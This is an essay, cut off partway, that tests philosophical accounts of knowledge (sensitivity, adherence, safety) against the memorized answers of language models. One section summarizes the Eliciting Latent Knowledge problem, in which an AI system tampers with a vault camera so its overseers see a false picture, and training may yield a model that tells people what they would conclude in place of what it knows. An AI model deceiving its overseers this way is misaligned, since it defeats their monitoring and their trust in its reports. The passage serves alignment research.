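# Sensitivity, safety and the memorized answers of neural networks

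## What it means for a network to memorize an answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training the network on examples. When a trained network answers a question correctly, it may have worked out the answer, much as a calculator works out a sum, or it may have memorized it. A memorized answer is one that the network gives because that question and answer, or a close copy, were in its training data. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long had a similar worry about people, who can believe something true without knowing it. They have proposed two tests, sensitivity and safety, for telling such beliefs from knowledge, and both can also be applied to the answers of networks.

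Suppose a town hall burned down in 1874 and a clerk recorded the fire in the town register. Years later, an encyclopedia editor copied the date from the register. A company later trained a network on text that included the encyclopedia's sentence "The town hall burned down in 1874." When someone asks the network when the town hall burned down, it answers "1874". The answer is true, and a chain of copying connects it to the fire. But nothing else in the training data bears on the date, so without that sentence the network could not have worked out the year.

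### What training leaves behind

The network here is a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. It takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. A chatbot picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. During training, the network is run on text that people have already written. The training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network's weights very slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

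When the network trains on the town hall sentence, the shift in its weights makes "1874" a little more probable after the words that precede it. One pass may leave too faint a trace to matter. If the sentence turns up several times, perhaps because other encyclopedias copied the first, "1874" can become by far the most likely continuation. The trace is spread across many weights that also serve other sentences, so nobody could find the sentence written out inside the network. Ammar Khodja and colleagues, in the opening paper of *The First Workshop on Large Language Model Memorization (L2M2)* (2025), treat a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" as having stored that fact somewhere in its weights. The network has stored the date of the fire in the same loose sense.

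Training then stops and the developers freeze the weights. Reynolds argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) that later changes in the facts cannot affect the output unless someone connects the network to a live source such as a search tool. If a historian proves next year that the clerk was wrong and the hall burned in 1873, the frozen network will still answer "1874".

### Three systems, and the degrees between them

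A lookup table is the simplest case of memorization. It stores questions with their answers and returns an answer only when the input exactly matches a stored question. It returns "1874" when given the town hall question in the stored wording, but returns nothing if a word is missing.

A second kind of system is a network that has fitted its training pairs and little else. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that networks often have more weights than training examples, which lets them memorize the data without arriving at a general solution. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced an extreme version by training small language models on random strings, which have no pattern to find, so any success has to come from memory. The models could memorize at most roughly 3.6 bits per weight.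 Unlike a lookup table, such a network has an output for every input, which matters a good deal for safety. If asked about a fire in the next town, which its training data never mentioned, it will probably still produce a year.

The third system is a large language model, which recalls some answers and works out others. It is often hard to tell which it has done. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that later gives the right number may be repeating the text, but it may also be able to multiply and could have answered without it. So finding a question and its answer in the training data does not prove that the model memorized the answer. The town hall is an easier case, because 1874 cannot be worked out by arithmetic.

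Large models cannot rely on memorization alone, because their training data far exceeds what they can store. One model that Morris and colleagues mention has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text, but at 3.6 bits per weight it can store less than 4 gigabytes. They found that models trained on real text memorize until their capacity is full, then begin to replace the details of particular examples with patterns that hold across many.

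Memorizing and generalizing are therefore matters of degree, and the balance differs from task to task. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, answering factual questions relies most on memorization, especially in larger models, while translation and reasoning rely more on generalization. A single answer can also draw on both. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), the parts of a network responsible for generalizing appeared to lie within the parts that were active when it recalled noisy training examples. In the town hall example, if a user asked when fire destroyed the old municipal building and the network answered "1874", the year would come from memory, but matching the new wording to the old sentence would take some general grasp of English. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) lists several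 competing measures of how much of an answer is memory, from word-for-word reproduction to a comparison with what the network would have done if it had not been trained on the example.

### Nearby worlds and methods

A belief is sensitive if the believer would have dropped it had the fact been otherwise, and safe if the believer could not easily have been wrong. Philosophers explain both conditions using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. Both tests depend mainly on nearby worlds, those that differ little from the actual one and could easily have come about. In one nearby world, a watchman puts out the first sparks in December 1874 and the hall burns the following month. In another, the fire happens just as it did, but the clerk mistakenly writes 1847 in the register. A world in which conspirators forged every record of the town's history is possible but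 distant, so it matters little to either test.

How close a possible world is to the actual one depends on what happens in it, and the data that a network receives can be a poor guide to that. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, illustrates this with a program that detects Covid from chest x-rays. If the patient had stood a few centimeters to one side, nearly every pixel might have changed, yet that world is very close to the actual one. By contrast, a world in which the patient is healthy and a hacker has replaced the x-ray with an exact copy of the original image is remote, even though the pixels are identical.

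Safety is vague in borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* recounts a case by Juan Comesaña, in which the host of a Halloween party has Judy direct the guests and will move the party if Michael turns up. One guest nearly comes dressed as a very convincing Michael, decides against it, and gets correct directions. Comesaña thinks this guest knows where the party is, even though he could easily have been misled. A defender of safety can reply that the world in which he wears the costume is not near enough to count. Nobody has a formula that settles such disputes, so any verdict on a network is somewhat vague too.

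Both tests also need the notion of a method, the way a belief or answer comes about, which stays fixed when we consider other worlds. Suppose a visitor learns the date of the fire from a plaque on the rebuilt hall. To judge whether she could easily have been wrong, we consider only worlds in which she reads the plaque, no matter how likely she was to guess instead.

Where the method begins is less obvious for a network. On a short reading, the method is to run these particular weights on this question. The weights are then the same in every world under consideration, so the network answers "1874" no matter when the hall burned. On a long reading, the method includes the whole route by which the date reached the answer, from the clerk and the editor through training to the reply. Then if the hall had burned in 1875, the clerk would presumably have written 1875, and the network would now answer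 "1875". Reynolds makes a closely related distinction between "derivative" answerability, which a model inherits from the people who checked and corrected its sources, and "live" answerability, which requires a current route from the facts to the output.

The definition of a method allows both readings, and the choice between them matters a good deal. The long reading has some merit. A woman who learned the date at school and has not thought about it since is also relying on a trace formed long ago, which will not change by itself if historians change their minds. Most people would still say that she knows the date, and if asked why, they would point to how she learned it.

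### Answers in place of beliefs

Epistemologists designed the sensitivity and safety tests for believers, and whether a network believes anything is disputed. But a network does have settled answers, which are answers it gives consistently when people repeat the question and nothing in the prompt pushes toward them. One reply is weak evidence that an answer is settled, because a chatbot picks its tokens partly by chance. A settled answer resembles a belief in the ways that matter for the two tests: it is true or false, it came about in a particular way, and it might have been different.

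The objection that networks have no beliefs comes in milder and stronger forms. Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, once wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything" because all it does is predict sequences. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that the remark was about the proper use of words. We normally apply "belief" to creatures that can go and check whether a pot is full of water, which a simple chatbot cannot do. The word fits better as developers add cameras, tools and bodies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend a much stronger form. They argue that only the speaker's intentions determine what a word means on a given occasion, such as whether "bat" refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Since language models have no such intentions,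 they conclude, their outputs mean nothing.

Other philosophers require less for a system to have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points to accounts on which having beliefs and desires is metaphysically undemanding, unlike having conscious experiences. On one such account, a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing the belief helps to predict what the system will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026) applied this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas (kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments) and asked about each case in 16 ways, including requests for a probability, plain decisions and bets. From some of the responses they inferred a single number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other responses. The predictions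 put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones.

That is decent evidence that talk of belief is useful for capable models, though Smolin and Wilder leave open whether there is more to belief than usefulness. Their cases also required judgment under uncertainty, which is quite different from recalling the year of a fire. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which accepts the same predictive standard, reports that language models' beliefs are less stable than those of people or animals and shift much more with context. This instability is a reason to require settled answers and to distrust single replies.

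We can apply the tests without deciding whether the network believes its answer. They require only a proposition, a method that produced it as an answer, and some idea of what the same method would have produced in other possible worlds. The epistemologist Colin Radford imagined a person in much the same position as the network. Albert takes a quiz on English history and answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He thinks he is guessing, but he gets most of the other questions right too, evidently because he once learned the dates and still remembers them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he does not know the date. Whichever view is right, we can still ask whether Albert would have answered differently if the queen had died in 1604.

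The person who reads the answer can also form a belief from it. Vandenburgh applies safety to this user, whose belief is safe if it is true in the similar worlds where the program gives the same output. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people gain true beliefs, and sometimes knowledge, by reading a meaning into what a model produces. So someone who is sure that networks believe nothing can treat every result about the answer "1874" as a result about the user who relies on it.

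### Eliciting latent knowledge

What a network knows can matter in practice. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond, while a camera shows the room to the owners. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then searches for actions whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while feeding the camera a false picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor would have to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. In that sense it seems to "know" that the diamond is gone, although the picture it outputs shows the diamond in place.

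Latent knowledge is what a model knows or represents about the world, whether or not its output reports it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. Christiano and colleagues show why training a model on questions that people can answer for themselves may not keep it honest on harder ones. The training could produce a model that translates its own representations into plain language, or one that works out what a human would conclude from the evidence they can see. As long as the people grading the answers make no mistakes, the two models give identical answers throughout training. They differ only when a trick is good enough to fool people, which is when overseers need the truth. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy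 that relies only on feedback about a model's behavior can guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is always correct.

ELK requires some account of what a model knows, because a solution succeeds only if the model never gives an answer that it knows to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues say that they have no formal definition of knowledge. They offer informal criteria, one of which is that some feature of the model's computation should reliably correlate with the fact in question, and they leave the final decision to human judgment. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model in some sense knows and believes things, and note that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge. A natural way to fill the gap would be to define knowledge by robustness, so that a model knows whatever its answers still get right when the circumstances or the wording change a little. Sensitivity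 and safety are two ways of making that idea precise, and memorized answers are a hard case for it because the two tests may give different results.

The claim to be tested is that a memorized answer is sensitive but unsafe. If the town hall had burned down in 1875, the register, the encyclopedia and the training data would all have given that date, and so would the network. But the network could easily have given a false date if the clerk had written the wrong year, or if the question had been about the fire in the next town.

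## Sensitivity: would the answer change if the fact had been different?

The sensitivity test is part of a theory of knowledge that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1981. As Nozick set it out in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridged version, a person S knows a proposition p when four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe it.
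4. If p were true, S would believe it.

Epistemologists call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence. When a belief meets both, Nozick says that it tracks the truth.

The fourth condition adds to the first two, which require that p is true and that S believes it, because it also covers nearby worlds in which p is still true but something else is different. Nozick's example is a man who has floated in a tank all his life while operators stimulate his brain. One day they give him the true belief that he is floating in a tank and having his brain stimulated. The fact that he is in the tank is part of what causes the belief, yet he does not seem to know that he is there. He meets the third condition, because he would not believe he was in the tank if he were not, but he fails the fourth, because the operators could easily have given him some other belief while he floated there.

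Nozick also uses the fourth condition to explain a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A dictator dies and the newspapers report it in their first edition. Then every paper and broadcaster falsely denies the story, and everyone who hears the denial either believes it or no longer knows what to think. One person happens to miss the denial and still believes the truth. A network could be in the same position. If a company gathered the network's training text on the morning of the first edition, the network would correctly answer that the dictator was dead, but text gathered a week later would probably have produced the opposite answer.

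### Why the method stays fixed

The four conditions give the wrong result in a case that Nozick raised. A grandmother watches her grandson running around outside and believes that he is well, and she surely knows it. But if he had been ill, he would have stayed at home, and to spare her worry the family would have told her that he was fine. She would still have believed that he was well, so her belief fails the third condition.

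Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, compares this with a familiar puzzle about causes. A thrown rock breaks a window that a bird would otherwise have flown into and broken a moment later. The rock caused the break, even though the window would have broken without it. Similarly, the sight of the boy causes the grandmother's belief, even though the family's lie would otherwise have caused the same belief.

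Nozick's remedy was to hold the method fixed. The revised third condition is that if p were not true and S used method M to settle whether p, S would not come to believe p by M. The fourth condition changes in the same way. The grandmother's method is looking at the boy, and if he were ill, she would see that something was wrong, so her belief is sensitive under the revised condition.

Whether the belief is sensitive then depends on what counts as the same method, and Barrington shows that the choice can go wrong in either direction. If the grandmother's method is "looking at Grandson", we can imagine that he would have sat reading if he were ill, and she would have thought he was well and absorbed in his book. If her method is "watching Grandson zip around", he has to be zipping around in every world we consider, whether he is well or ill. Her evidence then cannot vary, so no belief formed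 that way could be sensitive.

The short reading of a network's method has the same defect. It holds the weights fixed, and with them the network's evidence, so no memorized answer about a fact that could have been otherwise would be sensitive. No human memory would be sensitive either if we held the state of the person's brain fixed. The long reading, which starts with the clerk, avoids this problem. It has to fix the kinds of step involved (a clerk records, an editor copies, a company trains a network) and leave open what the clerk writes.

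### Two links between the fact and the answer

On the long reading, the date passes from the fire to the register and from the register to the answer. So the sensitivity of the answer seems to rest on two simpler claims:

- **Fact to record:** if the hall had not burned down in 1874, the register would not have given 1874.
- **Record to answer:** if the register had not given 1874, the network would not have answered "1874".

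It does not follow from these counterfactuals that if the hall had not burned down in 1874, the network would not have answered "1874", because counterfactuals do not chain in this way. The standard example, due to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, concerns J. Edgar Hoover, the anti-communist head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist. If he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It does not follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor. As the Open Logic Project's *Transitivity* explains, we judge the two premises in different worlds. In the closest world where Hoover is a communist, he was born in America and changed sides, but in the closest world where he was born in Russia, he grows up a loyal Soviet citizen.

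The same thing can happen with the town hall. Suppose the local newspaper went to press as soon as the first sparks appeared and announced that the hall had burned down. It did burn down that night, so the report was right and nobody reprinted it. If a watchman had put out the sparks and the hall had burned the following month, the clerk would have written 1875, so the first link holds. But the newspaper's mistake would have become famous, thousands of websites would have reproduced the front page, and the network would have learned "1874" from them.

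The second link also holds, because in the closest world where the register does not give 1874, the hall still burned down that year but the clerk wrote the wrong date. The newspaper report is still correct and still forgotten in that world, so the network gives the clerk's wrong date. Both links hold, yet the network would have answered "1874" even if the hall had not burned down that year.

Repeating the first premise's antecedent in the second premise repairs the chain. *Valid and Invalid Inference Rules for Counterfactuals* lists the plain chain as invalid but this version as valid: if A were the case, B would be; if A and B were both the case, C would be; therefore, if A were the case, C would be. This works because B is true in all the closest worlds where A is true. Those worlds are therefore also the closest ones where A and B are both true, so by the second premise C is true in them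 as well.

Repeating the antecedent matters because an added condition can turn a true conditional into a false one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals, a match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen.

The second link should therefore read: if the hall had not burned down in 1874, and the register had accordingly not given 1874, the network would not have answered "1874". Researchers can measure how closely answers follow training text by changing the text and training again, but this only tests cases like the clerk's slip, where the register changes and the fire does not. To reach a conclusion about sensitivity, we also have to assume that if the fire had been different, no other trace of it, like the famous front page, would have led the network to answer "1874" anyway.

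### Putting numbers on the links

Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, replaces the counterfactuals with conditional probabilities. Sensitivity then requires that the probability that S does not believe p, given that p is false, exceed some threshold. Adherence requires that the probability that S believes p, given that p is true, also exceed a threshold. How high to set each threshold depends on how much the person judging the case minds each kind of error. Arló-Costa (2006), in *Tracking Truth*, a review of the book in which Roush developed the theory, gives both thresholds as 0.95.

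Roush makes this change partly because similarity between worlds can pick out the wrong possibilities. Suppose you are looking at a tree. In one possible world, landscapers have dug it up and hauled it away. In another, a freak cosmic ray has just vaporized the tree and hangs in its place, looking exactly like it. The second world is physically more like ours, but it is so improbable that it seems irrelevant to whether you know there is a tree in front of you. Conditional probabilities weight every way p could be false by how probable it is.

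For an invented example, take a question with two possible answers: did the hall burn down before or after the railway reached the town? The true answer is "before", and the network gives it. Suppose that if the true answer had been "after", the records would have reflected this 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that the network's answers follow the records 98 percent of the time. The probability that the network would have dropped the answer "before" is then

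0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.931 + 0.001 = 0.932.

The network gets the first product right by following correct records. The records for the second are wrong, but the network departs from them and happens to give the right answer.

The result is below 0.95, although neither link was. *Tracking and Statistical Knowledge* states Roush's conditions with "at least" in place of "above", so each link meets a threshold of 0.95 but the whole chain does not. Roush notes the same effect when two fairly reliable processes run one after the other, since each adds its own errors. The effect is smaller for a question with many possible answers. If the records had given some other year and the network had got it wrong, it would rarely have answered 1874 by chance, so the probability of dropping "1874" would be close to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.951.

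This arithmetic needs a repair similar to the one made to the chain. The 98 percent has to be how often the network follows the records when the fact is different. Suppose that a famous mistaken front page would lead the network back to "before" in 70 percent of the cases where the records correctly said "after". The first product would shrink to 0.95 × 0.30, and the total would fall to 0.286. An experimenter who changed only the register's wording might still measure 98 percent.

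Sensitivity is also different from accuracy. Roush's *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* discusses Jonathan Adler's example of a factory where one widget in a thousand is defective. Smith approves every widget without looking and is right 99.9 percent of the time. Jones uses a detector that errs 0.3 percent of the time, so she is right slightly less often. Out of a million widgets, Smith approves all 1,000 defective ones, while Jones approves about three of them. Smith is certain to believe that a defective widget is sound, so his beliefs have no sensitivity. A network that answered "no" whenever it was asked whether a particular town hall had burned down might do very well on a test of a thousand towns, but its answers would have no sensitivity either.

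In his review, Arló-Costa objects that Roush has changed the subject, because conditional probabilities obey different logical laws from the counterfactuals in Nozick's theory. He also complains that Roush never settles whose probabilities these are. This second complaint matters for the invented figures, because the 95 percent might describe all town records, records of fires, or this particular clerk's entries, and each would probably give a different number. The calculation helps show how errors combine, but it is not enough to determine whether a real answer is sensitive.

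### Facts settled before training

The date of the fire is the most favorable case. Nothing that happens after training can change when the hall burned, so the frozen weights do no harm. On the long reading, if the fire had happened later, its date would have reached the network by the same route, and the network would not have answered "1874" unless there had been a famous front page or something like it.

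Sensitivity requires only that the network would not have answered 1874 if the hall had burned in a different year, even if it would not have given the right year either. If the hall had never burned, the encyclopedia would have had no sentence about the fire, and a network asked for the year might well have invented one. The invented year would hardly ever have been 1874, so the answer is sensitive in that case too.

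Adherence, Nozick's fourth condition, is less secure. If the clerk had mistakenly written 1847, the hall would still have burned down in 1874, but the network would not give that date. Whether that counts against the answer depends on how easily the clerk could have slipped and whether anyone would have noticed. If three newspapers and an insurance company had each recorded the date and their accounts had reached the training data, one slip would have made little difference. An answer that comes from a single record can therefore be sensitive but fail adherence.

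### Facts that can change after training

Suppose a company finishes training a network in March on text that names Ruth Adeyemi as the town's mayor. In October a user asks who the mayor is. The network answers "Ruth Adeyemi", and she is still in office, so the answer is true. But if she were not the mayor in October, that could easily be because she had resigned in the summer. The weights would have been the same, and the network would still have named her. The long reading of the method, which includes training, does not help, because training ended in March and a summer resignation could not have affected the weights.

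On the possible-worlds account that Nozick uses for illustration, the subject must drop the belief in all the closest worlds where p is false. If the mayor resigns in the summer in one of those worlds, the answer is insensitive, even if she could easily have lost the last election, two years before training, and the network would then have learned her rival's name. Roush's version makes sensitivity a matter of degree. Suppose 80 percent of the probability that she is not mayor in October comes from events after March. The network would miss all of those events. Even if it did as well with the rest as it did with the railway question, the probability that it would drop her name would be only 0.2 × 0.932, or about 0.19.

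The answer about the mayor lacks what Reynolds calls live answerability and has, at best, derivative answerability. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" for patterns of support for getting things right, while Nozick uses it for conditions on knowledge, but the two ideas fit together well here. Derivative answerability can be enough for a sensitive answer about the date of a fire, but a sensitive answer about the current mayor needs live answerability.

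A search tool can supply one, but Reynolds points out that a tool with an out-of-date index returns a record from the wrong time, so the network appears to be consulting the world when it is consulting another frozen text. A correction from a user can also work, but it lasts only until the conversation ends unless something stores it. Reynolds proposes testing for live answerability by comparing a frozen copy of a record with a live connection to the same source, both when the source changes and when it does not.

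Whether a network's answer is sensitive can depend on the time the question refers to. The answer to "Who was mayor in March?" may be sensitive, because that fact was settled by the end of training. The network draws on the same sentences to give the same name when asked "Who is the mayor?", but that answer is insensitive because it would stay the same if the mayor had changed since training.

Answers about more stable facts are harder to classify. A network that answers that Paris is the capital of France would still have done so if the government had moved to Lyon last week, but not if another city had become the capital centuries ago. A world that matches ours until last week seems closer, which would make the answer insensitive. On Roush's version, we weigh the two possibilities by their probabilities, and the result depends on what we take for granted. If we treat French history up to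 last week as certain, only recent changes remain to consider, but if we let the whole history vary, most of the ways for Paris not to be the capital lie in the distant past, and the training data would have reflected them.

### Stories that the sources would have told anyway

Suppose guidebooks say the masons who built the town hall hid a silver coin in its cornerstone. Nobody has ever checked, and the guidebooks would have printed the story whether or not there was a coin, because it is charming and brings in visitors. As it happens, one of the masons did hide a silver coin there. The network has memorized the story and correctly answers that the cornerstone contains a silver coin.

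The network's answer is insensitive only because its sources would not have changed if the fact had been different. The network itself may follow those sources perfectly. Reynolds makes a similar point about propaganda, which can leave traces in a network as lasting as those of scientific measurement. A network trained on propaganda inherits patterns shaped by what persuaded an audience. So an answer can be insensitive even if it comes from text about the fact and that text is true.

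The method clause solves a similar problem for the grandmother, but not for the network. She can look at the boy, which is a different method from listening to her family. Suppose a ministry announces every autumn that the harvest met its target, whatever the farmers brought in. One year the harvest does meet the target, and a network learns the announcement. If the harvest had failed, the network would have learned the same announcement in the same way. It is like a grandmother who never sees the boy and only hears about him from her family.

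A carefully made record can still fail to vary with the fact. Barrington imagines an official who authorizes a bomb that wipes out a whole country and concludes that a friend there, Frank, is dead. There was one absurdly unlikely way to survive, which nobody knew about. The closest world in which Frank is alive is one where the bomb fell and he survived by a fluke, since a world without the bomb would change the fate of everyone else in the country too. In that closest world, the official still believes Frank is dead.

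A town register could contain an entry of this kind. Suppose the clerk listed the caretaker among the dead because the caretaker had been locked inside the hall when it burned. If the caretaker had survived, he would probably have crawled out through the cellar unseen and left town, and the clerk would still have listed him as dead. The network's true answer that the caretaker died in the fire is therefore insensitive, even though the clerk had excellent grounds for the entry. Barrington counts the case of Frank against Nozick's theory, and many epistemologists prefer safety partly because sensitivity has trouble with well-supported inferences.

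### Necessary truths

A network that has memorized "7 × 8 = 56" presents a different difficulty. 7 × 8 is 56 in every possible world, so we can't check whether the network would have dropped the answer if it had been false. On the usual possible-worlds accounts, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is trivially true, so the answer passes the sensitivity test automatically, as would any other true answer in arithmetic. If a coin toss decided whether a network called an enormous number prime, and the network happened to be right, that answer would pass too.

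Roush prefers to say that sensitivity is undefined here. The probabilistic version has the same problem, because the probability that 7 × 8 is not 56 is zero, and the usual definition of conditional probability would require dividing by it. Arló-Costa recommends a more general theory of probability that allows conditions with probability zero. That may help with events that are possible but have probability zero, such as a dart landing on one exact point of a board, but it does not give us a world in which arithmetic is different.

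Adherence, the fourth condition, still distinguishes between memorized answers. Suppose the product 4,817 × 3,229 = 15,554,093 appeared in the training data only once, in a forum post, and the network memorized it. If the poster had mistyped a digit, the network would have repeated the error, so in that nearby world it would not have given the true answer. The product of 7 and 8 appears correctly in so many places that no single typing error would change the network's answer. Both answers are trivially sensitive, but only the second securely meets the adherence condition.

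Roush offers a substitute for sensitivity based on how beliefs relate to each other. To know that one proposition implies another, a person must usually believe the second when they believe the first, and must usually lack the first belief when they lack the second. For multiplication, we could ask whether a network that accepts that a room has seven rows of eight chairs also accepts that it has 56 chairs, and whether it would question the seven rows of eight if it rejected the total. A lookup table that stores only the string "7 × 8 = 56" would fail this test.

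Roush does not require a proof, or even an explanation of why the implication holds, since most people who know simple implications could give neither. So a network could satisfy the substitute condition even if it first learned the answer by rote.

### Which memorized answers are sensitive

Only some memorized answers are sensitive. The answer about the town hall is, as are answers about other facts that were settled before training and recorded by people who would have written something else if the facts had been different, provided that the network follows its sources and nothing else would then have misled it. The answers about the current mayor, the coin in the cornerstone and the caretaker are not sensitive, even though they are true and the network memorized them in the same way. The answer to 7 × 8 is sensitive only in a sense that is uninformative about the network.

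A network's answer can be sensitive even when other answers that follow from it are not. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly recounts a case by Fred Dretske, who held a view close to Nozick's. A visitor at a zoo looks at a zebra and believes that it is a zebra. If the animal had not been a zebra, it would have been something like a rhino, and the visitor would have noticed. If the animal is a zebra, then it is not a mule painted to look like one. But if it had been a painted mule, the visitor would still have believed that it was not.

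The date of the fire is a similar case. If the hall burned down in 1874, then the clerk did not write 1874 by mistake for 1875. But if the clerk had made that mistake, the network would still have answered "1874" and, if asked, would probably have said that the register was correct. A strict sensitivity theorist who grants that the network knows the date must therefore also say that it does not know that the clerk avoided this mistake. Keith DeRose called such combinations "abominable conjunctions", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they are the main reason most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge.

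Roush keeps the sensitivity condition but doesn't require all knowledge to meet it. On that view, a person can know something either by tracking it or by deducing it from other things they know. An insensitive answer might then still be knowledge if the network gave it because it followed from sensitive ones. This would not make the answers about the mayor or the coin knowledge, since the network has no sensitive answers to deduce them from.

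## How far a network's answers depend on its training data

No experiment on a network can settle whether the clerk would have written a different year. Researchers can more easily study how the network's answer depends on the record, because they can change the training text, retrain the network and see what it answers. The simplest change is to leave out one example.

### Leaving one example out

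Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a memorization score for classifiers, which are networks that assign a label to an input, such as "bird" to a photograph. For an example with input x and label y, the score is

P(network gives y for x, trained with the example) − P(network gives y for x, trained without it).

These are probabilities because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data can produce networks that answer differently. Feldman treats a label as memorized when its score is above a fixed value, such as 0.5.

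Suppose a company trains 100 networks on text that includes the encyclopedia's sentence about the town hall, and 92 of them answer "1874". It trains another 100 on the same text without that sentence, and 3 of them guess 1874. The score is 0.92 − 0.03 = 0.89. Now suppose the company repeats the test with a sentence that gives the sum of 6 and 7. Perhaps 99 networks in each group get the sum right, because the rest of the text teaches them to add. The score is then 0, even though the sentence was in the first group's training data. So the score can distinguish copied answers from ones the networks work out, which a search of the training data cannot do.

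Since the score averages over many runs, it describes a way of training networks, which suits the long reading of a network's method.

Feldman wanted to explain why accurate classifiers memorize so much. Large datasets contain many rare kinds of example, and some kinds appear only once. If a dataset has a single photograph of some unusual bird, the other photographs may give no clue to its label. One example is not enough for a learning algorithm to determine whether that kind is uncommon but will appear again, or is an outlier that won't. An algorithm that did not memorize such examples would get many of the uncommon kinds wrong, and in one of Feldman's calculations this raises its overall error rate by about 7 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If a mislabeled photograph resembles many correctly labeled ones, the network can infer the right label from them, but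 if it is the only one of its kind, the network can only learn the label it is given. The date of the fire is also the only example of its kind, so the network would memorize a clerk's error as readily as the correct date.

### From labels to documents

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to language models. They measured accuracy on a whole document rather than a label, as the share of its tokens that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. They trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, because training a new pair of models for every document would have taken far too much computation and the difference between two single runs would have been mostly noise. Any given document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from roughly 300. Its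 counterfactual memorization is the first group's average accuracy on it minus the second group's.

In a collection of news pages, a report typed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, a soup recipe 0.58, and a story about a suspended Texas student 0.28. A website's notice about new stock options scored only 0.04, because the models could learn nearly all of it from other notices produced from the same template.

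These scores measure how well a model predicts the document itself, but users ask questions in their own words. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured influence, which is the effect of one document on a model's accuracy on another. Including a report about a book by Pope Benedict XVI in the training data raised accuracy on a nearly identical report from a different website by about 12 percentage points. Influence is more relevant to how an answer depends on a record, because the record and the answer to a user's question are different texts.

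### Deleting a record and replacing it

To judge sensitivity, we usually need to compare the actual record with a contrary one, but the memorization score compares it with no record. The two comparisons can give very different results.

Suppose the question is whether the hall burned down before or after the railway reached the town, and 98 percent of networks trained with the record correctly answer "before". Without the record, 60 percent still do, because most fires in the region's old buildings happened early. The score is 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38, which is below Feldman's threshold. But if the record had given the answer as "after", perhaps only 2 percent would have answered "before". Replacing the record changes the share of "before" answers by 96 percentage points, while deleting it changes the share by only 38. A network that can make a good guess without the record may therefore give whichever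 answer the record contains almost every time and still have a low score.

Deleting the record of the fire from the training data is the right comparison for possible worlds in which the hall never burned. But for a date, or any other question where one of several answers must be true, the relevant worlds are mostly ones in which the record gives a different answer.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting training examples with rewriting them. They studied behavior, mainly whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, and selected the 2.5 percent of examples that seemed to affect it most. Deleting these examples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the responses strongly shifted the behavior toward that of the new responses. In another test, on refusing harmful requests, one model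 scored 0.841 on a standard benchmark. Deleting the examples that seemed to encourage refusal lowered the score to 0.825, a smaller drop than from deleting the same number of random examples (0.806). Rewriting the targeted examples to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.416. The study tested behavior rather than memorized facts, but its results are a good reason not to infer the effect of a contrary record from the effect of a missing one.

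*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct way to test how a model's factual answers depend on its training data. Researchers go back to a saved copy of a model from partway through training, edit the next batch of documents, and continue training on the edited batch. To test whether a model learned the capital of France from documents that mention both Paris and France, they can change those documents so that the names no longer appear together. The method requires finding the relevant documents, and Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that the existing ways of doing this do not fully explain what a model learns.

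### Facts with many records

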